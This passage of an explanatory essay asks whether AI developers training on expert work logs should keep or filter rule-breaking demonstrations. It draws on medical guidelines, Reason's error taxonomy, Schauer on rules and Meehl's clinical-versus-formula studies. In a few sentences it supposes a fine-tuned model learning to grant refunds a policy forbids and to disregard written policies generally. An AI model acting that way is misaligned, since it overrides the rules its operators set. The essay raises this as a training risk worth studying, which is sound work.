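# When experts break the rules: telling justified deviation from error in training demonstrations

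## Why rule-breaking in expert data is a problem for training

Developers train many AI systems on records of what skilled people did at work, such as the drugs a doctor ordered, the replies a claims handler sent or the route a driver took. Much of that work falls under written rules, explicit instructions for a whole class of cases, such as a clinical guideline, a checklist or a company policy. An expert may depart from a rule because she has noticed something about the case that the rule's writers did not allow for. Or she may have forgotten the rule, been in a hurry or always done it some other way.

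Any action that departs from the written rule for the case is a deviation, whether or not it was right. A deviation is justified if the expert had good reasons for it, given the facts and aims available to her at the time, and is an error otherwise. The developer usually has records of what the expert did but not why, so he cannot separate justified deviations from errors, and a model trained on the records learns from both.

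### How a model learns from demonstrations

A demonstration is a record of a person doing a task, which a developer uses as an example for a model. In its simplest form, it pairs the situation the person faced with the action she took. Imitation learning trains a model to choose the actions that demonstrators chose in the same situations. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) represents the data as a list of pairs (s₁, a₁), (s₂, a₂) and so on, where s is a situation and a is an action. The model has to use these pairs to approximate the expert's policy, a function that gives the probability of each possible action in a given situation.

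The most direct method, behavioural cloning, treats learning from demonstrations as ordinary prediction. Given a situation, the model assigns a probability to each available action, and training raises the probability of the action the expert took. A common penalty for one example is −log π(a|s), where π(a|s) is the probability the model gave to the expert's action a in situation s. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.22 if the model gave that action 80%, and 1.61 if it gave it 20%. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, describes the gap between the model's behaviour and the expert's as the learning signal. The formula has no term for whether the action was wise or complied with a rule.

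Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis use the example of a vehicle at a crossroads to show how little a single demonstration contains. The expert turns right, and the imitation learner receives only "turn right", so it cannot tell whether the choice was close or obvious. They add in their survey that imitation is not generally meant to produce a model better than its expert, though some methods try to go further.

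Supervised fine-tuning applies much the same idea to an existing model, typically a language model trained on a very large body of text. The developer trains it further on inputs paired with wanted outputs, usually applying the penalty described above to each successive piece of the output. Suppose the input is a customer's complaint together with the company's refund policy, and the output is an experienced agent's reply. If the agent granted a refund that the policy forbids, training makes the model more likely to grant one too.

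### Why developers want records of real work

Demonstrations made to order are expensive because experts have to stop working to produce them. A log is the stored trace of work (orders, clicks, routes, notes), usually kept for another purpose, such as billing or handing a patient over to the next shift. Logs already exist, are often enormous, and record people dealing with real cases.

Medicine has some of the largest sets of expert data. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) describes Comet, a family of models that the hospital records software company Epic trained on 115 billion medical events from 118 million patients. An event can be a diagnosis, a laboratory result, a medication order or the passage of time, and the models learn to predict the next one. Epic built Comet to forecast things like disease risk and hospital use, and it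 does not write prescriptions. But many of the events are doctors' decisions, and learning to predict those is effectively behavioural cloning. Given a patient's history and the heading of a new visit, the models predicted the visit's actual diagnoses, tests, drugs and procedures better than a method that simply repeated the patient's past events.

Records of office work are also becoming training data. On 17 November 2026, a bankruptcy judge approved Google's purchase of the internal records of Spirit Airlines, which had shut down in May. Smalley (2026), in *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google*, reports that the price was $10 million for about 100 million emails and half a billion Microsoft Teams messages, or less than two cents a message. Google has said it intends to train AI models on the data. According to TechSpot, the proposed purchase also covered spreadsheets,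 calendars, and data on aircraft operations and worker productivity.

To settle the flight attendants' objections, Google agreed as a term of the sale to exclude safety and disciplinary records, medical files and drug-test results. There are good privacy reasons for this, but if a supervisor at Spirit ever recorded that an employee had broken a procedure, along with the employee's explanation, that record would probably be in the excluded files.

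Meta has also tried to record work as it happens. In April 2026 it told its US staff that it would capture their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes to train AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. Its spokesman told reporters that the models need "real examples of how people actually use" computers (Khaleej Times, *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data*, 2026). According to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026), Meta suspended the programme after staff protests and the discovery that people across the company could access the data, and it has not explained whether it ever trained a model on the data.

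OpenAI has asked contractors for finished work from past or current jobs, along with the request that prompted it, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents*. A developer can at least learn from the request what the work was for, which isn't possible from a keystroke.

This shows that developers will pay for logs, but it is weaker evidence that logs are good training data. *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026), a news summary of the magazine's reporting on sales of defunct companies' files, notes that no company has released tests comparing training on such data with the alternatives. Some buyers also want the records for purposes other than imitation. The data firm Surge AI uses purchased archives to build simulated workplaces where agents practise tasks. The records supply the setting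 for these tasks and may also supply the model answers.

### A drug that the doctor did not order

Suppose a doctor sees a 76-year-old man with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can let clots form and cause a stroke. The guideline recommends an anticoagulant, a drug that slows clotting, but she does not order one.

She may have held off on the anticoagulant because the man mentioned on his way out that he takes over-the-counter ibuprofen every day for his knees. Ibuprofen can make the stomach bleed and an anticoagulant makes any bleeding worse, so she would want him off the painkiller before starting the new drug. Or she may have meant to order the anticoagulant but forgotten when the telephone rang, or she may never have come across the guideline.

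A doctor's reasoning would reveal whether she withheld an anticoagulant for a good reason or by mistake, but the log looks the same in both cases: a visit, a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, and no anticoagulant. *Curiosity-0826-4B* (Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues, 2026) describes the data format for Comet's successor, in which Epic turns a medication order into a short string of codes. The codes give the drug, its route and form, its dose and strength, and its frequency and quantity, but not the doctor's reason for ordering it. If she decides against a drug, there is no order event at all, and so nowhere to attach a reason.

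A log can still record some of what the expert knew. Curiosity's format includes medicines that patients report taking and distinguishes them from those that doctors ordered. If a nurse had entered the ibuprofen, a model could in principle have learned that anticoagulants are less common among patients who take it. The doctor might also have typed her reasoning into a free-text note, which a developer with access to the notes could search. In the case as described, neither happened, so the ibuprofen is private information, meaning a fact that the expert could use but the log does not contain.

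### Filter or keep

A developer has two simple options for this man's record and the many others like it, and each has a respectable argument behind it.

One answer is to filter out the demonstrations that break the rule, or to replace the expert's action with the one the rule prescribes. The argument is that a good guideline draws on far more evidence than any one practitioner will see, including trials on thousands of patients, and that departures from it are mostly errors caused by lapses, old habits, haste or ignorance. A model that learns by copying will copy those errors too.

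The other answer is to keep everything. People write a rule in advance for a whole class of cases, so they cannot list every fact that might matter in one of them. Experts notice such facts and depart from the rule when they have good reason to. A developer who discards those departures loses the part of the expert's skill that made the records worth buying. She is left with something close to the rulebook, which she already had.

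The arguments conflict less than they seem to, because a doctor can be right to break a rule for one patient even if the rule is right for most. Rules are written for classes of cases, so it hardly takes a study to show that they leave things out. The claim that rules summarise tested evidence is partly factual, and it is truer of some rules than others, since some recommendations rest on large trials and others on a committee's opinion.

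Whether to filter deviations out of training data or keep them depends on why experts deviate. The case for filtering depends on most deviations being noise, and the case for keeping them depends on experts mostly deviating because of facts the rule omits. Both are empirical claims about the share of deviations that are justified. The only way to measure that share is to take a set of deviations, find the reason for each and count, and the result may well differ between cardiologists and van drivers.

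Researchers in medical computing met this problem well before the current trade in office archives. Chen and Altman (2015) raised it in *Data-Mining Electronic Medical Records for Clinical Order Recommendations*. In their opening sentence, they state that medicine often lacks good evidence and that doctors apply established knowledge inconsistently where it exists. The first point favours learning from what doctors do, and the second favours following the guideline.

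Chen's group built OrderRex, a system that suggests medical orders based on past ones, much as an online shop suggests products. Atlas of Science's *OrderRex*, a plain-language account of the work, concedes that the key concern is whether common practice is also ideal practice. It then compares a doctor who relies on her own experience with one who can draw on that of thousands of colleagues. That is a fair point about doctors working alone, but it only partly supports keeping rule-breaking demonstrations in the training data. Pooling many doctors' decisions dilutes the mistakes that each makes separately, but not a mistake that most of them share.

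### What each mistake costs

In a hypothetical group of 100 patients with atrial fibrillation and identical logs, 80 get the anticoagulant and 20 do not. Eight of those 20 are taking ibuprofen that nobody recorded, so their doctors have good reason to wait. The other 12 go without the anticoagulant because a doctor forgot or did not know the guideline.

If a developer trains on all 100 records, the model gives a 20% probability of withholding the drug for every such patient, because that figure makes the average penalty smallest. A system that always takes the most probable action then prescribes to everyone, including the next eight patients on ibuprofen. A system that picks actions at random in proportion to their probabilities withholds the drug from about 20 of the next 100 patients, and on average fewer than two of those should have gone without it. If the developer filters out the deviations,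 the model always prescribes. So when the reason is missing from the log, keeping the deviations gains nothing in this example, and it does harm if the system chooses at random.

If the log does record the ibuprofen, however, the model can learn from the deviations to withhold the anticoagulant from patients who take the painkiller. Filtering deletes those examples and leaves only the patients on ibuprofen whose doctors prescribed the anticoagulant anyway, so the model learns that ibuprofen makes no difference. Dropping justified deviations therefore makes the model rigid, especially in the unusual cases for which people wanted an expert.

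Keeping errors in the training data can also do harm, depending on how the errors are distributed. Forgetting is scattered over many doctors and many kinds of patient, so a model that takes the most probable action will often avoid reproducing it. Ignorance tends to cluster. If a whole clinic never adopted the guideline, withholding the drug is normal in its records, and a model trained on them will reproduce it as good practice. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis warn that imperfect experts can pass on their errors in this way, particularly in edge cases, where there are few other examples to outweigh the bad ones. A model can also repeat a doctor's error far beyond her own patients, in any hospital that installs it.

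Language models raise a further worry because their input often includes the rule itself. If many training examples resemble the forbidden refund, pairing a policy with a reply that breaks it and giving no reason, the model may learn to largely ignore the text of policies in general, rather than just to be lenient about refunds. It may then ignore even policies that nobody has ever had reason to break. We would need experiments to find out how far this habit spreads.

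The two failures also differ in how easy they are to catch. A reviewer who compares a model's output with the guideline will find where the model has learned to break the rule, even if she can't tell which deviations are mistakes. She would miss the rigid model's failure, because its output always matches the guideline.

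## What makes a deviation justified

A reviewer needs a definition she can apply to each case to find out what share of deviations are justified. An expert can deviate from a rule he has never heard of or did not mean to break. His deviation is justified only if the facts and aims available to him at the time gave him better reason to break the rule than to follow it. Otherwise, it is an error.

Which facts count as "available" has to depend on whether they support the deviation or count against it. A fact can support a deviation only if the expert had it when he acted. It can count against the deviation if he had it then or would have found it with the ordinary care his job demands. A doctor who never opened the patient's chart can't defend his choice by saying he didn't know what was in it. The aims are those of the work, such as the patient's health and wishes or the employer's lawful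 business, so a wish to get home early doesn't count.

Whether a deviation is justified depends on what the expert could know at the time, not on how things turned out. Suppose two doctors with the same facts make the same choice for two similar patients, and only one patient has a stroke. The doctors reasoned equally well, so if the definition counted only one choice as justified, the difference would be due to chance. Outcomes are also a poor standard for training because a model has to act before anyone knows the outcome, so the most it can learn from an expert is how to use the facts at hand.

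Clinical trial researchers draw a similar line. *Protocol adherence for continuously titrated interventions in randomized trials* separates clinically justified deviations from the rest and suggests that a central panel help classify them, ideally without knowing which treatment each patient was assigned.

### Permitted, excused and lucky departures

An action that falls under a rule's own exception is permitted, so it is not strictly a deviation. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, gives the example of American police, who need a court order for electronic surveillance except in certain emergencies involving national security or organised crime. An officer who acts without an order in such an emergency is following the rule, but one who does so to stop some other kind of dangerous criminal is breaking it, even if breaking it is for the best.

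Outsiders can mistake a permitted action for a violation. After the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, the presidential commission mistook NASA's use of its formal waiver procedure for reckless waiving of requirements, according to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. Some exceptions are so broad that almost any justified deviation is also permitted. In AIRWAYS-2, a large British trial of ways to keep the airway open after cardiac arrest, the training stressed that paramedics were free to depart from the protocol in the patient's best interests. *Research paramedics' observations regarding the challenges and strategies employed* reports 870 deviations, or 9.4% of cases, but that total includes patients treated by the wrong paramedic, so it doesn't measure how often paramedics used this freedom.

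An excused deviation is wrong but blameless, or nearly so. In *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, a chapter of *The Human Contribution* (2008), the psychologist James Reason describes two people inspecting an oil pipeline. One jumps into the inspection pit and collapses in hydrogen sulphide, a deadly gas. The other was trained to radio for help and stay out, but jumps in to save his partner and collapses too. Reason writes that this has happened several times, with fatal results. Few people would blame the second man, but he knew enough to see that he should have stayed out.

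A lucky deviation is wrong but turns out well. A doctor who forgets to order an anticoagulant is lucky if the patient soon develops a bleeding ulcer that the drug would have made worse. Schauer thinks most societies would find it hard to punish people whose rule-breaking worked out. Nelson won the Battle of Copenhagen after ignoring an order to disengage, and Reason concedes that usually only the result of the battle settles whether such a violation by a general or admiral was correct.

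An employer deciding whom to discipline has to consider excuses, but for a developer, excused and lucky deviations are both errors, because a model that copies them will make the same bad choice in cases where luck doesn't prevent a bad outcome.

### Where deviations come from

Experts depart from written rules for reasons of very different kinds.

- The rule may leave out a fact that matters. German trauma surgeons have a guideline that strongly recommends a whole-body CT scan for severely injured patients. Fetz, Bieler and colleagues (2026), in *Adherence to strong recommendations of the German Polytrauma Guideline*, list an injury confined to the brain among the possible valid reasons for not doing one.
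- The rule may be outdated or wrong. When the Piper Alpha oil platform caught fire in 1988, the emergency procedure sent workers to the galley area, which lay in the path of a later fireball. Most of those who complied died. A group of divers climbed down towards the sea instead and survived.
- The client may want something else. A patient with atrial fibrillation might refuse an anticoagulant because he once watched his brother bleed to death on one.
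- Equipment or time may be missing. Some paramedics in AIRWAYS-2 reached patients without everything the protocol called for.
- The expert may slip. Before the explosions at Chernobyl in 1986, the operators let the reactor's power fall below the level that their test required.
- She may not know the rule. Petrochemical workers gave this as one of their reasons for not following formal procedures, in a list that Reason reproduces.
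- She may be serving herself. Reason mentions ships' officers who relieved the boredom of a voyage by sailing close to an approaching vessel to show off their skill, which contributed to several collisions.
- Her workplace may have drifted into a habit. In *What counts as a voiceable concern in decisions about speaking out*, a hospital interviewee recalls a clinician who was struck on arrival by how loosely staff could request blood for transfusion. After a while, the clinician said, "you just accept" it.

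Knowing the source of a deviation does not settle whether it was justified. A shortage can be a good reason for doing the next best thing, but it can't excuse everything done under it. The ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized in 1987 after leaving Zeebrugge with its bow doors open. It had two officers to supervise three widely spaced operations, which helps explain why nobody shut the doors but did not justify sailing with them open. A deviation can also harm people the expert never sees. *Reality rarely looks like the guidelines*, an interview study of doctors treating war wounds, found that they sometimes broke protocol for medical reasons and sometimes to stay on good terms with a patient. It warns that some of their deviations could breed antibiotic resistance, which would harm other patients.

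### Slips, mistakes and violations

Reason sorts unsafe acts by what the person intended. In a slip, the plan is sound but the person carries it out wrongly, as when Reason once put cat food in the teapot. A lapse is a similar failure of memory. In a mistake, the person does what she meant to do, but the plan was bad. Mistakes are much harder to detect than slips, and Reason adds, in a passage the Flight Safety Foundation quotes, that people may still argue about them after they are discovered. A violation is a deliberate departure from a rule, usually without meaning harm.

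James Reason uses the word "error" only for slips, lapses and mistakes. Here it also covers unjustified violations, because the developer wants to know whether the action is worth copying, and the expert's intention doesn't determine that.

His account of violations helps to explain which deviations will be common in a log. Routine violations are habitual short cuts, such as walking across the grass in a park because the paved path takes too long. People commit optimising violations for their own pleasure, as the bored ships' officers did. Exceptional violations happen in rare or novel situations, such as the gas-filled pit. A log will contain few exceptional violations and thousands of routine ones, so a model trained on it is much more likely to learn the short cuts as normal practice.

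Situational violations arise when the job seems impossible within the rules. After each accident, managers tend to ban whatever action contributed to it, so the list of allowed actions shrinks while the work stays the same. British Rail's rule book, for example, forbade shunters to stand between wagons while an engine was pushing them together. But some coupling shackles were too short to connect except at the moment the wagons met and the buffers were squashed, so the only immediate way to join them was to stand between the wagons. Reason says that workers who break a rule out of necessity often find the job easier that way and make it a habit. In British Rail's last years, an unacceptable number of shunters died each year between the buffers. Even when a job can't be done within the rules, breaking them is justified only if the job is worth the risk.

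Bad procedures are common in at least some industries. Reason reports that nearly 70% of human performance problems in the nuclear industry could be traced to them. His category includes procedures that were wrong or unworkable, but also ones that nobody could find or that workers had never heard of, so the figure is not an estimate of how many deviations were justified.

Following a bad rule can also be the wrong choice. Reason calls this mistaken compliance and gives the example of the workers who gathered in the galley area on Piper Alpha. A developer who filtered a dataset for compliance would keep demonstrations like theirs and discard those like the divers'.

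### How a workplace gets used to a problem

The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "normalisation of deviance" for a process she found in NASA's records of the years before the Challenger launch. *Targets for Firefighting Safety* (Vaughan, 1997) summarises it. Engineers expected the O-rings, rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, to come back undamaged. When one came back damaged, they analysed the problem, concluded that a second ring would hold if the first failed, and accepted the risk. That decision became a precedent for accepting the next damage. By mid-1985 the rings were eroding on every flight, and because the erosion matched the engineers' predictions, they took it as a sign that they understood the joint the rings sealed.

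Vaughan set out to study rule-breaking, but she found that NASA's managers had followed every launch decision rule. They had come to accept hardware that departed from its expected performance, and she called this the "normalization of deviance". She calls the managers' behaviour conformity, and the disaster "a mistake, not misconduct". People often use her phrase for staff who have stopped following the rules. *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, an article in Columbia Magazine, applies it to departures from safety protocols.

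So the original case contains no deviation in the sense used here, but the same process can weaken a written rule. People judge each small loosening against the previous one, as probably happened with the blood requests. A reviewer who asks only whether colleagues would have done the same will then approve almost anything the whole department does.

Asking what people could have known is a better test, but it doesn't always give a clear answer. In January 1985, a shuttle that had stood through three nights of about −7°C came back with the worst O-ring damage so far. The engineers suspected the cold but had no proof, thought such weather unlikely to return, and did not hurry to gather temperature data. Aerossurance cites the statistician Edward Tufte's view that a full display of the O-ring record would probably have changed the launch decision, but adds that it is unclear how much of that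 record anyone had collected in one place. Whether ordinary care required the engineers to collect it depends on engineering practice in 1985, which is hard to judge fairly for someone who knows the outcome.

### Why a general rule gets some cases wrong

Even a carefully written, up-to-date rule will sometimes give the wrong answer. Schauer's *Playing by the Rules* (1991) explains why. A rule has an "if" part, which picks out a class of cases, and a "then" part, which prescribes what to do about them. A review of the book in the *Alberta Law Review* (1993) sets out his argument using the rule "If there is a dog in the restaurant, take it away." The owner bans dogs because they are often annoying and she wants to spare diners annoyance. But the ban also excludes dogs that wouldn't annoy anyone, and it doesn't cover other sources of annoyance.

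The ban is therefore over-inclusive: it covers cases it should not, such as a well-behaved guide dog. It is also under-inclusive, because it misses cases it should cover, such as a pig or a bear. The owner can add exceptions, but Schauer argues that even a rule that seems to fit its purpose perfectly may fail in circumstances its writers could not have imagined.

The anticoagulant guideline was over-inclusive because it applied to the man who took ibuprofen every day, and his doctor had to break it to serve its purpose. Under-inclusion produces fewer deviations, because a doctor who gives the drug to a patient the guideline doesn't mention departs from it only if it also advises against treating anyone outside its list.

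Schauer distinguishes strict rules from rules of thumb. People set aside a rule of thumb whenever they can see that following it wouldn't serve its purpose. A strict rule is what he calls entrenched, so it gives them a reason to comply even when following it doesn't serve its purpose.

### Following a rule that gives the worse answer

One argument for following a rule even when it visibly fails is that people can plan around someone who always does the same thing. Schauer thinks this argument is often overstated. DeCew (1994), in her review of *Playing By the Rules*, explains that predictability alone is not enough for him, because people can also have it under rules they take seriously but remain free to revise.

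A more specific benefit of rules is that they help people coordinate. The master of the Herald of Free Enterprise could not see the bow doors from the bridge, and the ship's practice was to report only problems, so he took silence to mean that the doors were shut. When colleagues rely on a rule like this, someone who departs from it without telling them can lead them to make wrong decisions too.

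Schauer puts more weight on distrust of the person deciding. He asks whether it is immoral to prefer a procedure that makes six mistakes in a thousand to one that makes ten. Suppose a rule gives the wrong answer in 6 of 1,000 cases. An expert free to break it corrects 4 of those, but also breaks it in 8 cases where it was right. She makes 2 + 8 = 10 mistakes, and only 4 of her 12 deviations are improvements. If all mistakes do equal harm, letting her deviate reduces total harm only when more than half of her deviations are improvements. In this example, it would still reduce total harm if wrongly following the rule did more than twice as much harm as wrongly breaking it.

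An expert may be a poor judge of whether her own deviation is justified. Reason cites a study of 182 operators on a North Sea platform in which four factors explained 64% of the variation in rule-breaking. One factor was the operators' sense of their own superiority and skill, which may not match their real ability.

Schauer also values rules because they settle who gets to decide. A claims handler may be right that a customer deserves a refund, but the company may have kept that decision for itself. So the reasons for a deviation have to outweigh the rule's guidance on the case at hand, other people's reliance on the rule, the chance that the expert is wrong and any lack of authority to make the exception.

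Schauer points out that it can be rational for a person to break a rule when she judges that best, and equally rational for the system's designer to stop her, because the designer has to think about all the people who will misjudge. A developer training a model is in the designer's position. He could accept that an expert's deviation was justified and still want the model to follow the rule, if he doubts that the model can recognise the cases that call for an exception.

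### Guidelines as advice

Doctors can reply to Schauer that a professional guideline is advice and was never meant to bind them in every case. Fetz and colleagues chose "adherence" over "compliance" because practitioners may have legitimate grounds to deviate, such as the clinical situation or the patient's preferences. In the guideline they studied, doctors should carry out a strong recommendation for nearly all patients and a conditional one for most, and they may carry out an optional one. A doctor who departs from a conditional recommendation for a minority of her patients is doing what its writers expected.

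This is a good answer to the argument from authority. It also shows that a developer should record a recommendation's grade along with the deviation, because departing from weaker advice means less. It works less well against the argument from distrust. The arithmetic of the 12 deviations is the same whether the rule was an order or a suggestion, and a doctor who overrates her judgement will do worse by ignoring good advice. Fetz and colleagues themselves class adherence below 80% to strong recommendations as poor. The claims handler also can't use this reply, because her refund policy is an instruction from her employer.

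### Hard cases

Nurses in many hospitals have to scan a barcode on the patient's wristband and another on the drug, so that a computer can check both against the prescription. Van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues (2020), in *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode-assisted medication administration in hospitals*, used observations of 272 nurses giving 5,793 doses in four Dutch hospitals. For 62.7% of the doses, the nurse worked around the procedure, for instance by not scanning at all or by scanning drugs for several patients at once. The observers were to step in if they saw a potentially dangerous error, but never had to.

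The workarounds may do harm even when they save time. In *Association between workarounds and medication administration errors in bar-code-assisted medication administration*, van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues (2018) linked workarounds in Dutch hospitals to large numbers of medication errors. Lichtner and Dowding, in *Mindful Workarounds in Bar Code Medication Administration*, explain that nurses are supposed to deal with one patient at a time because drugs prepared in batches can get mixed up. Because such mix-ups are rare, a check against them will look like a waste of time on almost every round, even if it later catches one.

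Under this definition, some workarounds are justified and others are errors. If a patient has no wristband, a nurse who confirms his identity another way and gives him a drug he needs has a good reason. If the scanner works and she handles three patients together to finish sooner, that is an error, even if all three get the right drug. In the Dutch data, workload appears to be behind many of the workarounds. The odds of a workaround were 5.6 times as high with six or more patients per nurse as with five or fewer, while the patients' age and sex made no significant difference. Understaffing may excuse a nurse's shortcut, but it doesn't make the shortcut a good one to copy. *Why digital health fails silently* (2026) adds that workarounds can hide a system's faults from the people who could fix them, a harm the nurse is unlikely to notice.

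An expert can also take the right action for a bad reason. Suppose the doctor hears about the ibuprofen but withholds the anticoagulant only because ordering it would make her late for lunch. The deviation still counts as justified because she had a good reason available, even though she didn't use it, and the definition applies to the action, not to her character. Reason's scheme similarly separates whether an action was correct from whether it satisfied the person. If she had never heard about the ibuprofen, the deviation would have been lucky rather than justified.

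The doctor's action in this case is safe for a model to copy if the ibuprofen appears in the model's input, but it isn't safe to copy her rationale, the reason she actually acted. A doctor who skips orders when she is hungry will also skip them for patients who need the drug. A reviewer who can establish the rationale should therefore record it separately from the verdict on the action.

Two experts may deviate from a rule in opposite directions on the same facts. Say a guideline recommends a standard dose, and one doctor gives less because she fears bleeding while another gives more because he fears a stroke. If there is a single best dose and results get steadily worse on either side of it, the lower and higher doses can't both be better than the standard one. At least one of the doctors has made an error, unless their patients want different things. Reasonable experts can weigh thin evidence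 differently, but if the evidence is too thin to favour either direction, neither doctor had better reason to depart from the guideline than to follow it.

Two experts can break a rule in opposite ways and both be justified, if following the rule would be worse than either deviation. For example, two drivers told to stay in their lane find it blocked by a fallen tree, with clear road on both sides. One swerves left and the other swerves right, and both deviations are justified. A developer who took their disagreement as proof of error would discard at least one good demonstration, and a model that learned the average of their steering would drive into the tree.

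## Tacit knowledge and the case for and against expert judgement

A deviation is justified only if the expert had good reasons for it, and experts often can't say what their reasons were. A nurse may call a doctor to a baby whose chart looks normal and say only that something seems wrong. She may have recognised an early sign of illness that the hospital's protocol leaves out, or she may be mistaken. Psychologists have argued since the 1950s about how much to trust judgements like hers.

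### Knowledge that people can't put into words

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi used the word "tacit" for knowledge that people show in skilled action but cannot fully state. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) wrote, "There are things that we know but cannot tell." He knew how to ride a bicycle and swim, but he could not explain how he kept his balance or stayed afloat.

The sociologist Harry Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, divides tacit knowledge into relational, somatic and collective knowledge. Relational tacit knowledge is whatever people could describe if someone put in the effort, according to Chicago Reference's summary of his book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*. For example, everyone on a ward may know which surgeon expects a telephone call before a change of drug, so nobody has written it down. Somatic tacit knowledge is what our bodies can do but we can't describe,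 such as balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge comes from living among other people. For example, a cyclist in traffic has to judge whether a driver will give way, which depends on local customs that keep changing and that nobody could list in full.

A developer can get relational knowledge by interviewing the staff. Interviews give her much less somatic and collective knowledge, so for those she has to rely on demonstrations.

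Tacit knowledge is knowledge the expert can't put into words, whereas information is private if it is missing from the log, even if the expert could easily state it. The doctor whose patient took ibuprofen could have stated that fact in one sentence, but nobody logged it. Suppose the nurse is reacting to a slight change in the baby's colour without realising it. Her skill is tacit, and the colour is private information because nobody recorded it, so a model can't learn to use it. But if she is reacting to a pattern in heart-rate readings that the monitor stores, a model could learn the pattern from her decisions even though she could never have explained it. Missing information is therefore a worse problem for imitation learning than an expert's inability to explain her decisions.

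### Formulas against clinicians

The case against crediting experts starts with the American psychologist Paul Meehl. In 1954 he reviewed about 20 studies that compared clinicians' predictions about people, made by thinking over the facts, with predictions from a formula that combined the facts in a fixed way. The formula did at least as well in every study, according to Grove and Meehl (1996) in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*.

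Sarbin's 1943 study, one of the early ones, is especially relevant to private information. College counsellors predicted the grades of new students, and so did a formula that used only an aptitude test score and the student's high school record. The counsellors had both of those, along with an interviewer's notes, further test results, an eight-page form about the student's life and an interview of their own. Despite this extra information, they predicted women's grades only about as well as the formula did, and men's grades less well.

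*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), a later, much larger review of studies of health and behaviour, found that formulas and other mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate on average than clinicians. In an earlier tally from the same project, Grove and Meehl reported that 64 of 136 studies favoured the formula, 8 favoured the clinician and 64 showed roughly equal accuracy. They counted a study for one side only if the difference was fairly large, equivalent to being right 60% of the time instead of 50%.

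The clinicians had at least as much information as the formula in all of these studies, and more in most. Their experience and years of training made little or no difference to how they compared with the formula, which weakens the case for crediting a deviation because a senior person made it. Grove and Meehl had hoped to find areas where clinicians do better, but the 8 studies in which they did had nothing obvious in common.

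These results allow a rough estimate of how often departures from a formula are right. If the prediction is yes or no, exactly one side is right whenever the clinician and the formula disagree. If they disagree on 30 of 100 patients and are equally accurate overall, the clinician is right in 15 of the 30 disagreements. If the formula is instead right for 60 of the 100 patients and the clinician for 50, the clinician is right in only 10 of the 30. In these examples, a developer who treated every departure as expertise would be wrong at least half the time.

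The comparison with written rules is imperfect. Many of the formulas came from statistical analysis of past outcomes, whereas some written rules come from a committee's opinion. Grove and Meehl would reply that even a formula based on the pooled opinions of a clinic's own staff would almost certainly do as well as the staff do now. They also studied predictions, and a doctor who withholds a drug because her patient refuses it hasn't made a prediction error.

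A more serious difference is that an expert who breaks a rule chooses when to break it. Grove and Meehl left out some studies in which clinicians could decline to judge a case, because the clinicians might have skipped the hard ones. This made the comparison fair, but the tally therefore mostly covers clinicians who had to judge every case. It is weaker evidence about an expert who almost always follows the rule and departs from it only when she is sure.

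### A clinician and a model of the same clinician

In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) found that he could improve on experts' judgements without knowing any right answers. He used ratings that Meehl had collected from 29 clinical psychologists. Each psychologist had rated how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic, based on a personality-test profile of 11 scores.

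For each psychologist, Goldberg calculated the weighted sum of the 11 scores that best reproduced that psychologist's ratings. He built these models without using the patients' actual diagnoses. When he compared the models and the psychologists' ratings with the diagnoses, the model was more accurate than the psychologist in 25 of 29 cases. The average correlation with the diagnoses was .31 for the models and .28 for the psychologists. Even when Goldberg built each model from a tenth of the profiles and tested it on the rest, it did better than the psychologist 72% of the time.

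This works because a clinician's ratings combine the weights she usually gives to each score with random variation. She gets tired, bored and distracted, so she may rate the same profile differently on different days. Fitting a weighted sum to hundreds of her ratings recovers her usual weights, and most of the random variation cancels out. The model then applies those weights the same way every time.

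Goldberg used an equation, developed by earlier researchers, that separates the two effects:

accuracy of the clinician = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

accuracy of the model = G × Rₑ

Here Rₑ is how well the best possible weighted sum predicts the diagnoses, and G is how closely the clinician's weighted sum agrees with that best one. Rₛ is how closely her ratings follow her own weights. C measures whether her departures from her weights are any good. It is the correlation between the part of her ratings that her weights don't explain and the part of the diagnoses that the best weights don't explain.

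The averages in Goldberg's data were G = .68, Rₑ = .46, Rₛ = .77 and C = .08. The model's accuracy is therefore .68 × .46, or about .31. The clinician loses about .07 of that because she applies her weights inconsistently (Rₛ is below 1). She regains a little under .05 from the second term, because her departures from her own policy contain some real insight. The loss is larger than the gain, so deleting all her departures improved the predictions, which is the strongest argument for treating deviations as noise.

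A weighted sum can predict well even where the truth is more complicated than a sum. Goldberg cites an experiment by Yntema and Torgerson in which people learned, with feedback, to judge objects by their size, shape and colour. The experimenters chose a pattern in which these features interacted. After training, the correct answers correlated .84 with one participant's answers and .89 with a weighted-sum model of that participant's answers.

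But Goldberg's gains were small, and one of his results supports the experts. When he averaged the ratings of all 29 psychologists, the correlation rose to .35, but it fell to .33 when he replaced that average with a model of it. Averaging had already removed much of the random variation, so a larger share of what the model discarded was useful. A departure that many experts make in the same kind of case therefore deserves more credit than one a single expert makes once, though it could still be a shared mistake.

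The psychologists also saw only the 11 scores that the models used. No psychologist could have known that a patient had just lost a child or was taking a drug that causes hallucinations. Goldberg's study is good evidence about how people use facts in the record, but it can't show what happens when an expert deviates because of a fact missing from the record.

### The broken leg

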